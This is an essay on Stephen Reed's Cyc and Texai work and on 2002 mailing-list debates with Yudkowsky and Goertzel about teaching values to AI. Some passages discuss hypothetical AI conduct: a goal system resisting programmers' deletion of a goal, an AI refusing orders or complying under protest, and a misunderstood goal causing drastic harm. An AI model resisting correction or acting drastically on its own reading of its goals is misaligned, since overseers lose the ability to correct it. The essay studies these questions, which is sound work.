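# Stephen Reed on making artificial general intelligence friendly through taught values

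## Reed, Cyc and the case for explicit knowledge, to May 2002

Stephen Reed is an artificial intelligence researcher in Austin, Texas. He spent seven years at Cycorp, the company that builds the commonsense knowledge base Cyc, and after leaving in 2006 he started his own AI project, Texai. In the spring of 2002 he joined SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the Singularity, the expected moment when machines surpass human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast to predict. On SL4 and on later lists about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to learn and reason across most subjects as people do), Reed argued for starting with explicit knowledge written in formal logic and letting human mentors add to it.

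Reed's exchanges with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, bear on a dispute over taught values, which an AI acquires because people state, explain or demonstrate them to it. Anyone who teaches values to a machine needs some reason to expect that it will act on them, and will keep doing so after it becomes cleverer than its teachers. In June 2002, though, Yudkowsky (2002) sided with Reed in *Military Friendly AI* on whether military work would by itself corrupt a young AI.

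### Friendly AI and seed AI

Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list, meant more for advanced subjects than for going over the basics again. Its members used two of his terms as common vocabulary.

The first was Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for AI systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and that act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. Because the definition also covers far more advanced systems, a method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or holds a false belief will fail in the long term. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. The programmers could not list the right action for every situation either.

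Yudkowsky illustrated that last point with an imaginary planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side produces fewer, which can be tested. A Friendly traffic controller there needs the wish to prevent accidents, and can then use the evidence to choose a side. Distinguishing wishes from beliefs is useful for thinking about Cyc, which held a very large number of beliefs in 2002.

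The second term, seed AI, was one Yudkowsky said he had invented, in a 1999 mailing-list exchange. He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. By February 2002 he had added friendliness to the definition. In a message that month, Yudkowsky (2002) equated seed AI with general AI plus self-improving AI plus Friendly AI, and guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort and the other two parts 10% each.

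List members disagreed about the order in which a seed AI would acquire its abilities. Yudkowsky expected its understanding of source code to develop well ahead of its understanding of human language. Goertzel (2002), an AI researcher then working on a system called Novamente, replied in June that programming demands harder reasoning than ordinary language does, and that an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could drastically improve its own code. Reed's plan, which began with human knowledge, was closer to Goertzel's order.

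### How Cyc stores knowledge

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) used sentences such as "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box" to explain the decision to write common sense by hand. A reader picks the right meaning of "pen" from what they already know about boxes and pens, and counting how often words occur together does not supply that knowledge. A program therefore needs common sense before it can learn much by reading, yet reading looked like the natural way to get common sense. Lenat's solution was to enter about a million axioms by hand, after which the program could begin to learn facts close to those it already had. The entries are facts too obvious for textbooks to state, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

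Cyc's language, CycL, has terms, which stand for concepts, and predicates, which stand for relationships between them. A predicate applied to terms makes an assertion. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, describe two predicates that carry much of the structure: *isa* places a thing in a class, and *genls* places a class inside a more general class. The everyday fact that dogs are mammals becomes:

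(genls Dog Mammal)

Suppose someone now adds that a particular animal, Fido, is a dog:

(isa Fido Dog)

The axiom that defines *genls* licenses the next step. For any classes A and B and any thing x, if (genls A B) and (isa x A) both hold, then (isa x B) holds. Cyc can conclude:

(isa Fido Mammal)

Everything Cyc records about mammals in general now applies to Fido. Reed (2002) gave nearly the same example on a web-standards mailing list on 29 May. Cyc would answer yes if asked whether a dog has fur, because dogs are a subclass of mammals and mammals have the fur property. It would answer no for a plant, because plants and animals share no members and Cyc has no record of anything but animals having fur. The second answer is less secure because it depends partly on nobody having entered a counterexample.

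In *Mapping Ontologies into Cyc*, Reed and Lenat (2002) print a longer chain of this kind, Cyc's justification for the statement that no person is a country. Eight subclass links lead from Person up through Primate, Mammal and Animal to a class of living objects. Four more lead from IndependentCountry up through Organization to a class of artefacts, and a single assertion declares living objects and artefacts disjoint. When Cyc's parser read the word "Algerian" as a kind of person, this conclusion kept the program from classifying the word as a place.

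Almost all of this knowledge has exceptions. As Lenat put it, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore puts each assertion into one or more contexts, also called microtheories, which state their assumptions, such as that the people involved are healthy or that there is enough light. An assertion counts as true by default within its context. When assertions conflict, the program compares the arguments for and against instead of multiplying probabilities.

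### The post of 20 May 2002

Reed came to Cycorp from business programming. The Org's *Stephen Reed*, a short career profile, lists a degree in applied mathematics from Stony Brook, programming jobs at Convergys and FPL from 1985, and a start at Cycorp in 1999. In *Roadmap for the Texai project*, Reed (2007) recalled being Cycorp's first manager for Rapid Knowledge Formation, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that aimed to let subject experts teach Cyc without learning logic. The programme's tools used simple dialogue. Reed and Lenat give the example of an expert who types that something named TR1 can kill people. Cyc responds with questions about whether TR1 also kills a broader group, such as primates or mammals, and whether it kills by infection, wounding or some other means.

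In his introductory message to SL4, Reed wrote "We are working hard to create a real AI", and another member, Michael Roy Ames, asked for details. Reed's reply of 20 May (Reed, 2002) is mostly a list. It begins with Cycorp's premise that a commonsense knowledge base and a robust logical language are the foundation for an AI. Reed labelled this the "Good Old Fashioned AI" notion. Five years later, he called the emphasis on symbolic logic "a disputed hypothesis".

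By Reed's count, Cyc had over 100,000 terms in a single hierarchy, over 10,000 relationships, and over 1 million facts sorted into contexts. It also had a lexicon of 10,000 English terms, enough to parse some simple sentences, and a planner adapted from open-source software. Its inference engine was powerful, but Reed acknowledged that Cycorp had chosen a language that could express nearly anything, which meant Cyc was not guaranteed to find an answer.

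He was just as open about how thin the knowledge was. A million facts spread over 100,000 terms comes to about 10 assertions per term, and Reed acknowledged that this is "very far short of what an AI needs to know about a concept". He also granted that Yudkowsky's writings described the shortcomings of semantic networks well. (Yudkowsky had complained that Cyc had plenty of syntax and very little semantics, so that it might understand "before" or "cause" but not "ball" or "red".)

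The average of 10 assertions per term understates what Cyc could conclude, because a term inherits from the classes above it. Lenat had therefore called the exact number of assertions a red herring, since one general statement that professions rarely overlap replaces a million particular ones about surgeons, masons and plumbers. But Reed knew how inheritance worked and still judged the average far too low, and it did not rise as Cyc grew. Matuszek and colleagues later reported 2.2 million assertions for 250,000 terms, or roughly nine per term.

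Reed then listed what Cyc did not yet have:

- reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats behaviour that has earned a reward
- goal-directed behaviour
- tasks that it starts itself
- robust understanding of natural language
- inference with fuzzy logic, although it could represent fuzzy terms
- self-modifying code
- "many other aspects of AI"

### Facts about values

The gaps in that list matter more for taught values than the shortage of facts does. CycL was well suited to describing what people value. Lenat designed it to express what someone believes or wants, proposed using it to record a user's values, and gave as a sample entry the rule that drivers need not make eye contact while they talk. Given the assertion that people disapprove of theft, Cyc could infer that they would disapprove of a particular burglary. It would print that conclusion if asked but do nothing else with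 it, because no part of the system preferred one outcome to another or chose actions by that preference. On Yudkowsky's imaginary planet, Cyc could have stored the accident statistics for both sides of the road and the fact that everyone wants fewer accidents, but it would have had no such preference itself.

Cycorp's first product, Cyc-Secure, is a real example of this. Reed wrote in the May post that it used Cyc's planner to find ways an adversary could compromise a computer network, and that a strategic military facility was using it. The program had to represent the goal of breaking in and plan towards it, but that goal was the imagined attacker's, not that of the customer, who wanted to keep attackers out. A planner arguably does pursue a goal while it runs, but a user supplies that goal and the next query replaces it.

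Reed began looking for the missing machinery almost at once. His SL4 post of 29 June, *Albus / NIST / RMA* (Reed, 2002), describes a control architecture that James Albus had developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for factory automation and automated vehicles. It runs in a loop in which sensors take in data, the system updates its model of the world, a value-judgment component assigns goodness to what the system perceives and reinforces the associated behaviour, and another component sends new commands to the actuators. Reed was preparing a presentation to persuade Cycorp to rebuild the design around Cyc's own reasoning, but warned that he might fail because the design was so different from what Cyc did. His work plan from that November, *Cycorp Intent of Work* (Reed, 2002), includes a "goal-oriented hierarchical control structure supporting machine learning and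 reflection", but it does not mention Albus, and the structure's only job there is to match terms from outside vocabularies to Cyc's.

### Three steps to a seed AI

The May post also contains a plan, in three lines. Cycorp's researchers, Reed wrote, "(naturally) believe that the KB is the key", KB being the knowledge base, and at some time in the future they would:

1. extend Cyc's vocabulary so that it can represent its own behaviour;
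2. introduce behaviour that the content of the knowledge base governs;
3. elaborate that behaviour until it amounts to a seed AI.

Small parts of the first two steps already existed or were planned. CycL could express statements about its own terms, such as who created the term for dogs and when. Reed and Lenat were also giving Cyc a vocabulary for software in general by translating a standard modelling language for computer systems into assertions. For the second step, they planned a driver program for web services that would take its instructions from the knowledge base, so that an engineer could change what the program did by editing assertions instead of code. The post covers the third step in one line and gives no method, although the self-improvement would have to come from that step. Reed promised that all of this work would go into OpenCyc, the free subset of Cyc, for SL4's members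 to examine and extend.

Reed does not discuss friendliness in the post, so what follows is inferred from his plan. If assertions govern behaviour, a mentor could teach a value by adding an assertion, in the same language and perhaps with the same dialogue tools as any other piece of knowledge. "People dislike being deceived" would remain a fact about people, and not one of the system's own values, until the part of the program that selects actions used it or a rule derived from it. Such a design is attractive because anyone could read the values, trace a decision back through the assertions behind it, as with the dog and its fur, and correct the one that was wrong.

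The same design leaves taught values vulnerable because of how Cyc worked. A system that had completed the third step could presumably edit the assertions that governed it, including the ones its mentors most wanted it to keep. A value stored like Cyc's other knowledge would also hold only by default and within a context, and somebody would have to decide which exceptions could defeat it. Reed had described how Cyc's inference engine sacrificed the guarantee of reaching every conclusion its knowledge supported. A rule against harming people would therefore not stop a machine from opening a valve if the machine failed to work out that doing so would harm someone.

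## The SL4 exchange of June 2002: what an AI learns from the people who raise it

Reed worked on military-funded projects at Cycorp, so whether such work would spoil a young AI was a practical question for him. The source for his answer is Yudkowsky's reply of 27 June 2002, which restates Reed's argument and agrees with it. The argument is that conscientious people serve in armies, follow orders and write software for weapons, so a young Friendly AI ought to be able to do such work too without "moral damage", meaning lasting harm to the AI's own values rather than harm to the people it fights.

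The comparison with soldiers has an obvious flaw, because war changes people. Yudkowsky granted that killing for what seem like good reasons might tend to corrupt a human, but he did not expect an AI to share that weakness. In his version of the argument, the soldiers are evidence that a decent person can sincerely believe military work to be right. The rest of the argument depends on what an AI does with what such a person tells it. He had set out a theory of that a year earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*.

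### Programmers' statements as evidence

In Yudkowsky's design, when a programmer types "X is Friendly," the AI treats the sentence as sensory data rather than automatically adopting X as a goal. It estimates how likely the programmer would be to type those words if they were true and if they were false, then adjusts its belief by Bayes' theorem.

One of his worked examples concerns an action X that the AI is 90% sure is Friendly. The AI expects its programmers to comment on most things and almost never to condemn something harmless. Spread over 100,000 possible worlds, his figures, which are only illustrative, look like this:

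| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer types "X is unFriendly", only the 9,009 worlds in the middle column remain possible, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. This raises the AI's confidence that X is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%. The increase is so large mainly because the programmer would rarely type the sentence if it were false, as the 9 in the top row shows.

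By the same arithmetic, programmers whom the AI finds to be dishonest can teach it almost nothing by approving actions. The programmers in the table wrongly approve 100 out of 10,000 unFriendly actions. Suppose the AI discovers that they approve whatever is convenient, and raises its estimate to 5,000. Hearing "X is Friendly" now raises its confidence that X is Friendly only from 90% to 93.5%. Yudkowsky warned against exaggeration for a similar reason. If one in five of the statements that programmers label 99% certain turns out to be wrong, the AI will start to read "99%" as 80%.

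He thought a deliberate lie was far worse than an honest error. Programmers who are wrong about one question may still be right about how to detect mistakes, so the AI can use the methods they taught it to find the error. But an AI that catches them lying must also suspect those methods and their assurance that they can be trusted.

Treating statements as evidence also keeps the AI's goals open to correction. Yudkowsky described an AI with three final goals that it regards as correct by definition, whose programmers want to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self would then pursue only two of its three current goals, so it resists the change. His alternative was an AI that regards its goals as a provisional description of something outside itself, which the programmers know more about than it does. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has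 a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. This AI has a reason to keep listening to its programmers, because they may know what the description leaves out.

### Causal validity

Yudkowsky also wanted an AI that could recover if its teachers were wrong. He proposed causal validity, in which the AI regards its goals and code as the result of a chain of causes that began with what its makers were trying to do. The AI then repairs whatever entered the chain by accident.

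He illustrated this with an AI that sets out to type the word "friendly", but something unplanned puts a "q" after the "fr". Unless the AI has some particular reason to prefer "frqendly", it deletes the letter and continues. A programmer's typing error and a badly designed goal system both count as the same sort of accident. The AI's standard is what its makers meant and, beyond that, what they would have meant if they had reasoned well.

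To apply that standard, the AI needs some idea of the reasons behind its instructions. Yudkowsky imagined programmers telling a traffic AI, one vehicle at a time, that each should travel at 40 miles per hour. After some four thousand such statements, they tell it with very low confidence that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 39. The AI will probably still think 40 more likely, because it has formed expectations about whatever lies behind the instructions. Yudkowsky called this a tiny amount of independence from the programmers. An AI that had learned the principles behind people's moral judgments could similarly conclude that its teachers had broken their own rule.

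He acknowledged a circularity, since a young AI believes that its programmers are reliable because they told it so. He answered that their reliability can be tested. If they give 100 statements a confidence of 95%, about 95 should turn out to be true. This works well for "curiosity leads to discoveries", which an AI can try out, but "this war is just" is harder to check. That judgment depends partly on facts, such as who attacked first, and Yudkowsky argued that everyone relies on factual beliefs to reach moral views. But two people can agree on all the facts of a war and still disagree about whether it was just. In 2001 he called it "still very tentative" to conclude that an AI built this way could handle any moral problem that a human could.

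### Why Yudkowsky agreed with Reed

Yudkowsky began by admitting that he would have preferred to call military development too dangerous. He had no plans to do it himself but could find no "wiggle room" in his theory to rule it out. In that theory, a researcher who believes a war is right tells the AI so, and the AI learns what an honest, fallible person believes. If the researcher was wrong, the grown AI finds the error and corrects it. An infant Friendly AI that fought in an unjust war should "say 'Oops' and get over it" when it grows up.

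He also saw no way for such an AI to come to like attacking people. In *Creating Friendly AI*, an action is desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to its final goal. A thousand successful missions would teach it a great deal about fighting without giving it any reason to want to fight. This was a prediction about a design that existed only on paper, and the argument does not cover a system that simply repeats whatever has earned it a reward.

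The "Oops" would also come too late for anyone the AI had wrongly killed. The same problem appears in a comic dialogue in *Creating Friendly AI*. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. Because it has causal validity, it readily accepts that this was a misunderstanding, but by then it has transformed the Midwest. Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI check with its programmers before doing anything drastic, but if the researcher sincerely supported a war, they would tell the AI to go ahead.

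Yudkowsky said a teacher could permanently damage a Friendly AI by telling it something the teacher did not believe, and that anyone could do so by giving bad content or feedback to the mechanisms it uses to correct itself and grow morally. He saw a risk of both in a military project and thought commanders were a greater danger than combat.

To explain why, he imagined that his own institute sold small AIs for targeting advertisements, and that one of them refused to target cigarette ads. The institute would refund the customer and hold an enormous celebration, because the AI had corrected its programmers' moral arguments. He expected a military project to react differently if its AI refused to fight. The staff would probably first override it, then offer it rationalizations for the war. These would attack the parts of the system responsible for correcting mistakes. If the AI saw through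 them, the staff might alter it directly to make it comply, which he wrote would "definitely break Friendliness development".

Yudkowsky suspected that armies would not understand what they were buying. A manufacturer can sell the same missile to both sides in a war, but he strongly suspected that if two copies of a Friendly AI were fighting on opposite sides and could talk to each other, at least one would stop. He cited Robin Hanson's work on why agents who reason well about their own reasoning cannot agree to disagree. He thought a Friendly AI could be a soldier of conscience, prepared to die rather than fight for the wrong side, but could not be a weapon. If someone familiar with the military told him that a general would never accept this, he would take it as a strong reason not to build a seed AI with weapons funding.

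He therefore agreed with Reed less fully than "Stephen Reed is right" suggests. He accepted that the work itself was harmless to the AI, but left open whether any military employer could be trusted to supervise it. He added that a commercial developer, or anyone who answered to a higher authority with other priorities, could do the same damage.

### An order to fight an unjust war

Yudkowsky also applied his theory to a harder case, in which a researcher tells the AI that a war is unjust but asks it to fight anyway. The researcher argues that fighting will keep the funding coming, and that the AI will eventually grow up and save more lives than it took. The researcher also asks the AI not to second-guess the ethics, because it is still too young. Yudkowsky thought only a very alien mind could go along with this without moral aftereffects, and that an AI would be that alien.

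The case passes his test of honesty because the researcher conceals nothing. It also resembles what *Creating Friendly AI* recommends telling a young system, which is that something will eventually lead to Friendliness and that the system is too young to understand why. Yudkowsky thought it perfectly proper for an AI to record that its programmers were probably wrong, and that it was complying only because it was young and unsure and could correct the matter later.

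The request not to second-guess is harder to reconcile with the rest of the reply. If the researcher only wants the AI to act now and save its doubts for later, the AI can still correct itself. But discouraging the doubts themselves would be bad feedback to its moral growth, one of the things Yudkowsky said could do permanent damage. The imagined order ends with "Just do it", which fits the first reading better.

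But suppose the AI then concludes for itself that it should refuse. By the standard of the cigarette ads, the researcher should welcome this, but the refusal would cut off the funding that was the reason for fighting. The researcher now has the same motive as the commanders to override the AI. A person in that position is also likely to rationalize, and may sincerely pass the rationalizations on. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection, allowing that one could argue that nobody who attempted such an "ethical juggling act" should be trusted to develop the AI.

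His reply is a consistent account of what a single honest order would do. It is much less reassuring about an AI that spends its whole childhood taking such orders from people who need it to keep obeying.

### Foundation or raw material

Reed and Yudkowsky agreed about military work but differed on how an AI should use what its teachers say. In Reed's plan of May 2002, the contents of the knowledge base would eventually govern the AI's behaviour. If values worked the same way, an assertion such as "this war is just" would help govern the AI until something removed or outweighed it, so a lot would depend on the mentors being right.

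Yudkowsky treated the same assertion as raw material. He wrote that a structurally Friendly goal system is distinguished by its ability to overcome programmers' mistakes. In a later wiki summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair likewise ranks the content of friendliness below an architecture that can recover from "nearly certain" programmer errors.

Reed's conclusion about soldiers is easier to defend under Yudkowsky's design than under Reed's own. An AI governed by its stored assertions would come out of an unjust war with the justifications for that war among the values it acts on. The May plan did not explain how the AI would come to doubt them.

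Even so, Yudkowsky thought an AI would need to be taught some correct content to find the right answer, much as a seed AI needs some working code before it can improve its code. Its trust in its programmers has to come from somewhere, as does the rule that their later statements override earlier ones. His design therefore depends less on particular values than on the methods for revising them. A mistake in those methods could be harder to find, because the AI would use them to look for it. Yudkowsky hoped causal validity would let the AI repair even those mistakes.

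### Learning by example

Reed and Yudkowsky both focused mostly on what teachers state explicitly. On 23 June, Goertzel argued on SL4 that an AI would learn much from people implicitly, by working with them in shared environments, even if its teachers could not describe the patterns of thought they were passing on.

Yudkowsky asked what kind of knowledge this was and what algorithm would extract "abstract thought-patterns" from a record of what people had said. He predicted that "nothing will happen" if Goertzel did not know in advance how this would work. He was not even sure that people learned thought-patterns from one another.

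Goertzel replied that it was a kind of procedure learning, in which the procedures were ways of thinking instead of physical actions. His Novamente system would learn them with its general procedure-learning mechanism, given suitable settings. His example was mathematical proof. Textbooks seldom state which strategies tend to work in which situations, but everyone who learns advanced mathematics picks this up by reading proofs and asking questions about them. Programmers learn in a similar way from other people's code and from experienced colleagues, and would learn far more slowly without that help.

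These examples are good evidence that people acquire skills that nobody has managed to write down. They do not answer Yudkowsky's question about algorithms, since Goertzel named a mechanism without explaining how it would pick out the right pattern. They also do not show that values would pass to a learner in the same way. A learner can notice that a bad proof strategy fails to produce proofs, but a bad value may never produce a failure that the learner would recognize.

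If values can pass by example, though, honest speech is not enough to protect a young AI. The researcher in Yudkowsky's hard case truthfully tells the AI that the war is unjust, then shows it how a person sets that judgment aside for money. A system that learned as Goertzel proposed might pick that up as a procedure. Yudkowsky thought an AI might detect rationalization even through a keyboard, so his AI might notice the same conduct, but it was supposed to treat it as evidence about the researcher, not as a habit to copy.

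Implicit learning is also awkward for a plan that starts from explicit assertions. Goertzel observed that people try to put their knowledge of programming into declarative form "with only limited success". If moral judgment is similar, a mentor who typed in every moral rule they could think of would still leave out much of what they knew.

Goertzel did not want to leave ethics to example alone. *I've just read Ben's article*, a message to the AGI mailing list, summarizes his May 2002 essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*. According to that summary, he favoured combining hard wiring with teaching, and saw the most general ethical goals as candidates for hard wiring where this was not too difficult. Yudkowsky had already argued that a seed AI could still doubt beliefs written directly into its source code. It would eventually realize that its programmers had written the code as well, and would have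 no more reason to trust the code than to trust the programmers.

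## Texai and teaching by conversation, 2006 onwards

Reed left Cycorp in August 2006 to build an English dialogue system that could learn from people with no training in logic. Cycorp had earlier proposed a general system of this kind for DARPA's Rapid Knowledge Formation programme, and Reed was the company's first manager of that programme. In December 2007 he complained that the system Cycorp delivered was "much more narrowly tailored" to the subjects chosen for DARPA's evaluations, and that Cycorp made little use of it afterwards. He believed he knew how to build the original design, with a few improvements.

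Cycorp's final report on the project partly supports this. Matthews (2004), in *KRAKEN*, acknowledged that changing the test subject had slowed the general work because the team had to adapt its tools. But he listed other Cycorp projects that reused parts of the system, including a terrorism knowledge base and a program that answered chemistry questions.

### Three years of experts teaching Cyc

Before the programme, a specialist in formal logic had to learn a subject from an expert and then translate it into CycL. Cycorp built a set of tools called KRAKEN so that experts could enter their knowledge themselves, and the programme tested the tools once a year.

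In the first year, molecular biology graduate students spent several weeks entering material from an undergraduate textbook. Four of them together wrote three general rules, and Matthews called the quality mediocre. The textbook often described molecules as if they were acting on purpose, which caused trouble because CycL did not allow that vocabulary for inanimate things. The tool that worked best asked the expert questions about each new term.

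In the second evaluation, two military experts had a week to describe two battle plans and write rules for criticizing them. They entered 489 facts, from which Cyc deduced another 850. Their rate of 10.87 facts an hour was just above the target of 10. They also wrote 10 rules, which were more complicated than the biologists' and worked together in chains of inference.

An outside company ran the evaluation for the first two years, and Cycorp ran it itself in the third. Three military veterans taught Cyc how to judge how terrain affects what troops can see. The veterans already used flowcharts to explain this to one another, so Cycorp built a tool for drawing them. Each box held a question, and each arrow showed which question Cyc should ask next. One question was whether there was high ground near the attackers' route, and a "yes" led to the question of whether vehicles could reach it. The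 expert then linked the two questions so that the second applied only to the high ground found by the first.

Over two weeks the veterans made 2,251 assertions, each working at a rate of 40 to 52 an hour. Cycorp's own ontologists, who normally wrote such knowledge, managed 13 to 37. The comparison overstates the veterans' advantage. Matthews allowed that the ontologists' work may have been more complex, and the drawing tool produced assertions automatically as the veterans drew. An ontologist also had to add some boxes to connect the veterans' work. Still, going from three mediocre rules to most of a working flowchart was real progress.

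Explicit knowledge is easy to correct only if somebody reads it carefully, and an example in the report shows how an error could go unnoticed. One expert labelled a box as a query for high ground between 0.25 and 18 kilometres from the route. Cyc's paraphrase of the precise query specifies ground at least 18 kilometres away. The error may be in the query or only in the paraphrase, but Matthews printed the label and the paraphrase without mentioning the difference.

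The evaluations are weaker evidence for teaching by conversation, which is what Reed wanted. The experts entered knowledge fastest when Cycorp gave them diagrams and menus. KRAKEN handled simple sentences fairly well, but it could not link a pronoun to its referent in an earlier sentence, and Matthews thought a deep understanding of most ordinary text was beyond the state of the art.

### From a sentence to propositions

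Reed nevertheless made English the main way of teaching Texai. *Bootstrap Dialog* (Reed, 2009), a paper for the second conference on AGI, took up Alan Turing's proposal to build a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. The education would start from a small, hand-written part of English, just large enough for the program to learn more. Reed (2008) told the AGI mailing list that he wanted the program to begin with adult competence in a very limited set of sentence patterns, rather than with baby talk. "A multitude of mentors" would then teach it the next increment of language and skills, and so on until it was improving itself.

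Reed built the grammar by writing his own version of Luc Steels's software and giving it rules based on Jerry Ball's grammar. As Reed (2008) explained that April, Ball's software could not run in reverse to produce sentences, while Steels's did not cover English well and could not process a sentence one word at a time.

His worked example is "the book is on the table", in a conversation where the program already has a record of a room and a book. The program first looks up the possible meanings. "Book" could be a bound volume or a book of matches. "On" could mean resting on a surface or, for a device, switched on. The phrase "on the table" could also mean open to negotiation.

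Grammar rules then fit the words together from left to right. One rule matches a preposition followed immediately by an expression that refers to an object. Given "on the table", it makes the table the object of "on" and leaves a place for whatever is on it. Because the program never goes back to an earlier word, it keeps several possible readings at once, up to a limit of perhaps four.

Each reading produces propositions in three parts. For "the book", the bound-volume reading has four, two of which are, in simplified form:

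(BookCopy-1 type BookCopy)

(BookCopy-1 type PreviouslyIntroducedThing)

The first is that the thing is a copy of a book. The second is that it has already come up in the conversation, which is presumably what "the" adds. The matchbook reading has four propositions of its own.

The program uses common sense to choose between readings. It follows links through the knowledge base from both the room and the table. The two trails meet because rooms may contain furniture and a table is furniture, and the program adds this connection to its propositions. The connection favours reading "table" as a physical table rather than a negotiation.

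Finally, the program links propositions that share a term and sets conflicting ones against each other. Activation spreads through this network until it settles, and the program chooses the reading with the highest score. The bound volume, unlike the matchbook, shares the term BookCopy with the book already under discussion, so the program should conclude that a particular book is lying on a particular table.

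The program keeps its record of the parse so a mentor can ask why a rule did not apply. To produce a sentence, it runs the same rules in reverse, then parses the result to check that it would understand it.

### Teaching new words and grammar

Reed's program could already process the book sentence, but the teaching was still a plan. WordNet, a database of English words, supplied about 113,000 groups of synonyms, but only 12,000 had links to terms in OpenCyc. Mentors would help complete the relevant links. They would also teach Texai the sentence patterns common in dictionary definitions, so that it could convert the definitions into logic.

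Reed conceded that defining words by other words might seem "circular and shallow", but thought it would be good enough for answering questions. At first the program would have direct experience only of language and its mentors.

He sketched how a lesson might go. A mentor asks whether Texai understands "The book is on neuroscience", and it objects that neuroscience is not a physical location. The mentor explains that "on" here means "about". Texai asks whether this would work for any scientific field, and the mentor eventually allows any topic. When the mentor later tries "the book is on fire", Texai takes fire to be the book's subject. The mentor supplies the more common meaning, then rejects a suggestion to extend it to other kinds of decomposition, such as rot.

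This is a sensible way to teach, because the program asks before it generalizes. But permission to use any topic led directly to the mistake about fire, which the mentor discovered only by happening to ask about that sentence.

The first version would also have been hard for ordinary people to use, because Reed initially expected mentors to enter the meaning of an idiom in RDF, a formal notation for three-part statements. He left finding a better way to future experiments.

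### The roadmap and Jim Lewis's objection

Jim Lewis, a member of an AGI discussion group, spent several minutes on Texai's website but couldn't work out its approach. Reed responded by posting a roadmap in which the dialogue system would come first, followed by a network of control nodes modelled on the work of James Albus. He wrote that "motivated humans" would mentor the nodes in English.

Reed's interest in Albus went back to the SL4 post of June 2002, when he was planning to pitch the design to Cycorp. In that post, he wrote that each module runs its own control loop, reports what it perceives to the modules above it and receives tasks from them. For any given high-level goal, the modules form a tree. The roadmap added human teachers to this design.

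*Bootstrap Dialog* suggests that the teachers would be members of human organizations. Reed proposed giving each member one or more agents to stand in for them in their various roles. A purchasing manager, for instance, might teach one agent to deal with suppliers and another to prepare budgets. The agents would belong to "mission-oriented agencies", spread over many computers.

Lewis thought the plan was too ambitious and preferred work on separate components of AGI. He also objected to starting with a large knowledge base built by hand, because he thought AGI should be about "programming knowledge acquisition instead of programming knowledge". He admitted that he did not know much about Cyc.

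Reed largely agreed with the principle. He too wanted software that could learn from more people than "programmers, logicians and philosophers". He expected to write only a little more knowledge by hand, mostly about verbs and the events they describe, so that the program could handle its starting vocabulary. If his hypothesis was correct, the program could learn the rest of its vocabulary through dialogue.

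That reply narrows the disagreement to how much a program must know before it can learn. It does not settle the question, because Reed was promising to teach words and Lewis was asking about knowledge in general. The experience at Cycorp partly supports both of them. Experts added knowledge that nobody had programmed, but they relied on a very large hand-built knowledge base and a tool designed around the way they already explained their subject.

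Reed also wanted Texai to eventually program itself in machine code, with "no source code, just bits". He expected this to make it perhaps ten times faster. It would also remove part of the appeal of explicit knowledge, because people might still be able to read the system's assertions, but the program that acted on them would be much harder to read.

### Facts, skills and values

Reed worked out the teaching of facts in most detail. A mentor explains something or approves a generalization, and the program stores the result as propositions.

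Reed considered skills more important than vocabulary but explained less about how they would be learned. *Bootstrap Dialog* calls learning skills the "really important step" after vocabulary but gives no procedure for it. The closest evidence from the Cycorp project is the terrain flowchart, which the experts drew to teach Cyc what to ask and in what order, instead of explaining the procedure in conversation.

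Reed discusses mentors repeatedly in his messages about the roadmap, his September 2008 post and *Bootstrap Dialog*, but he does not mention friendliness or explain how a mentor would instil a value. He may still have had views on the subject, as he had argued about the morals of a young AI on SL4 in 2002, but these writings contain no worked-out method for teaching values.

The obvious place for values in the Albus design is its value-judgment component. Making a node honest would mean changing how this component rates what the node perceives. Telling the node that people value honesty would only add a fact, as with Cyc, and Reed did not say whether conversation could change the ratings.

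Reed himself programmed a few preferences into Texai, such as using fewer words and choosing ones the listener probably knew. Texai also kept a model of what each user believed and selected sentences to change those beliefs. *Bootstrap Dialog* has a rule against telling people what they already know, but none against telling them something false.

A node that receives good orders from above might not need values of its own, but the node at the top of the hierarchy still would. Reed did not say who would teach that node, or what would happen if an organization's mission was bad.

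Texai's many mentors might also contradict one another, and *Bootstrap Dialog* does not explain how the system would resolve this. KRAKEN kept each user's contributions separate, which protected users from one another's mistakes. Texai's agents would share a cloud with no isolated copies. Contradictions may not matter much for language, since "on" can have several meanings. But if one mentor tells an agent to mislead a customer and another forbids it, the agent cannot obey both.

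### What became of Texai

By 2009 Reed had a dictionary of about 10.4 million statements, a text chat interface, a parser that could handle his example, and a sentence generator whose planning he called rudimentary. Progress on the parser had been slow. In September 2008 he had just spent six weeks on his third rewrite of the grammar software to fix an error in its logic. He hoped the software might eventually read more than five words a second, faster than a person.

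Reed had not yet tested the central idea, that a small starting language would let mentors teach the rest. *Bootstrap Dialog* leaves this to future experiments and reports no lesson with an actual mentor. An outside list of projects, *AGI* (2009), briefly described Texai as an open-source attempt to combine commonsense knowledge with language processing.

Five years later, in *Bitcoin Cooperative Proof-of-Stake*, Reed (2014) proposed rebuilding the Bitcoin network around a hierarchy of software agents. He planned to launch it in early 2016, but Bitcoin never adopted the design. The paper does not mention Texai, although its specialized agents, spread across many computers, resemble the ones he had planned for Texai.

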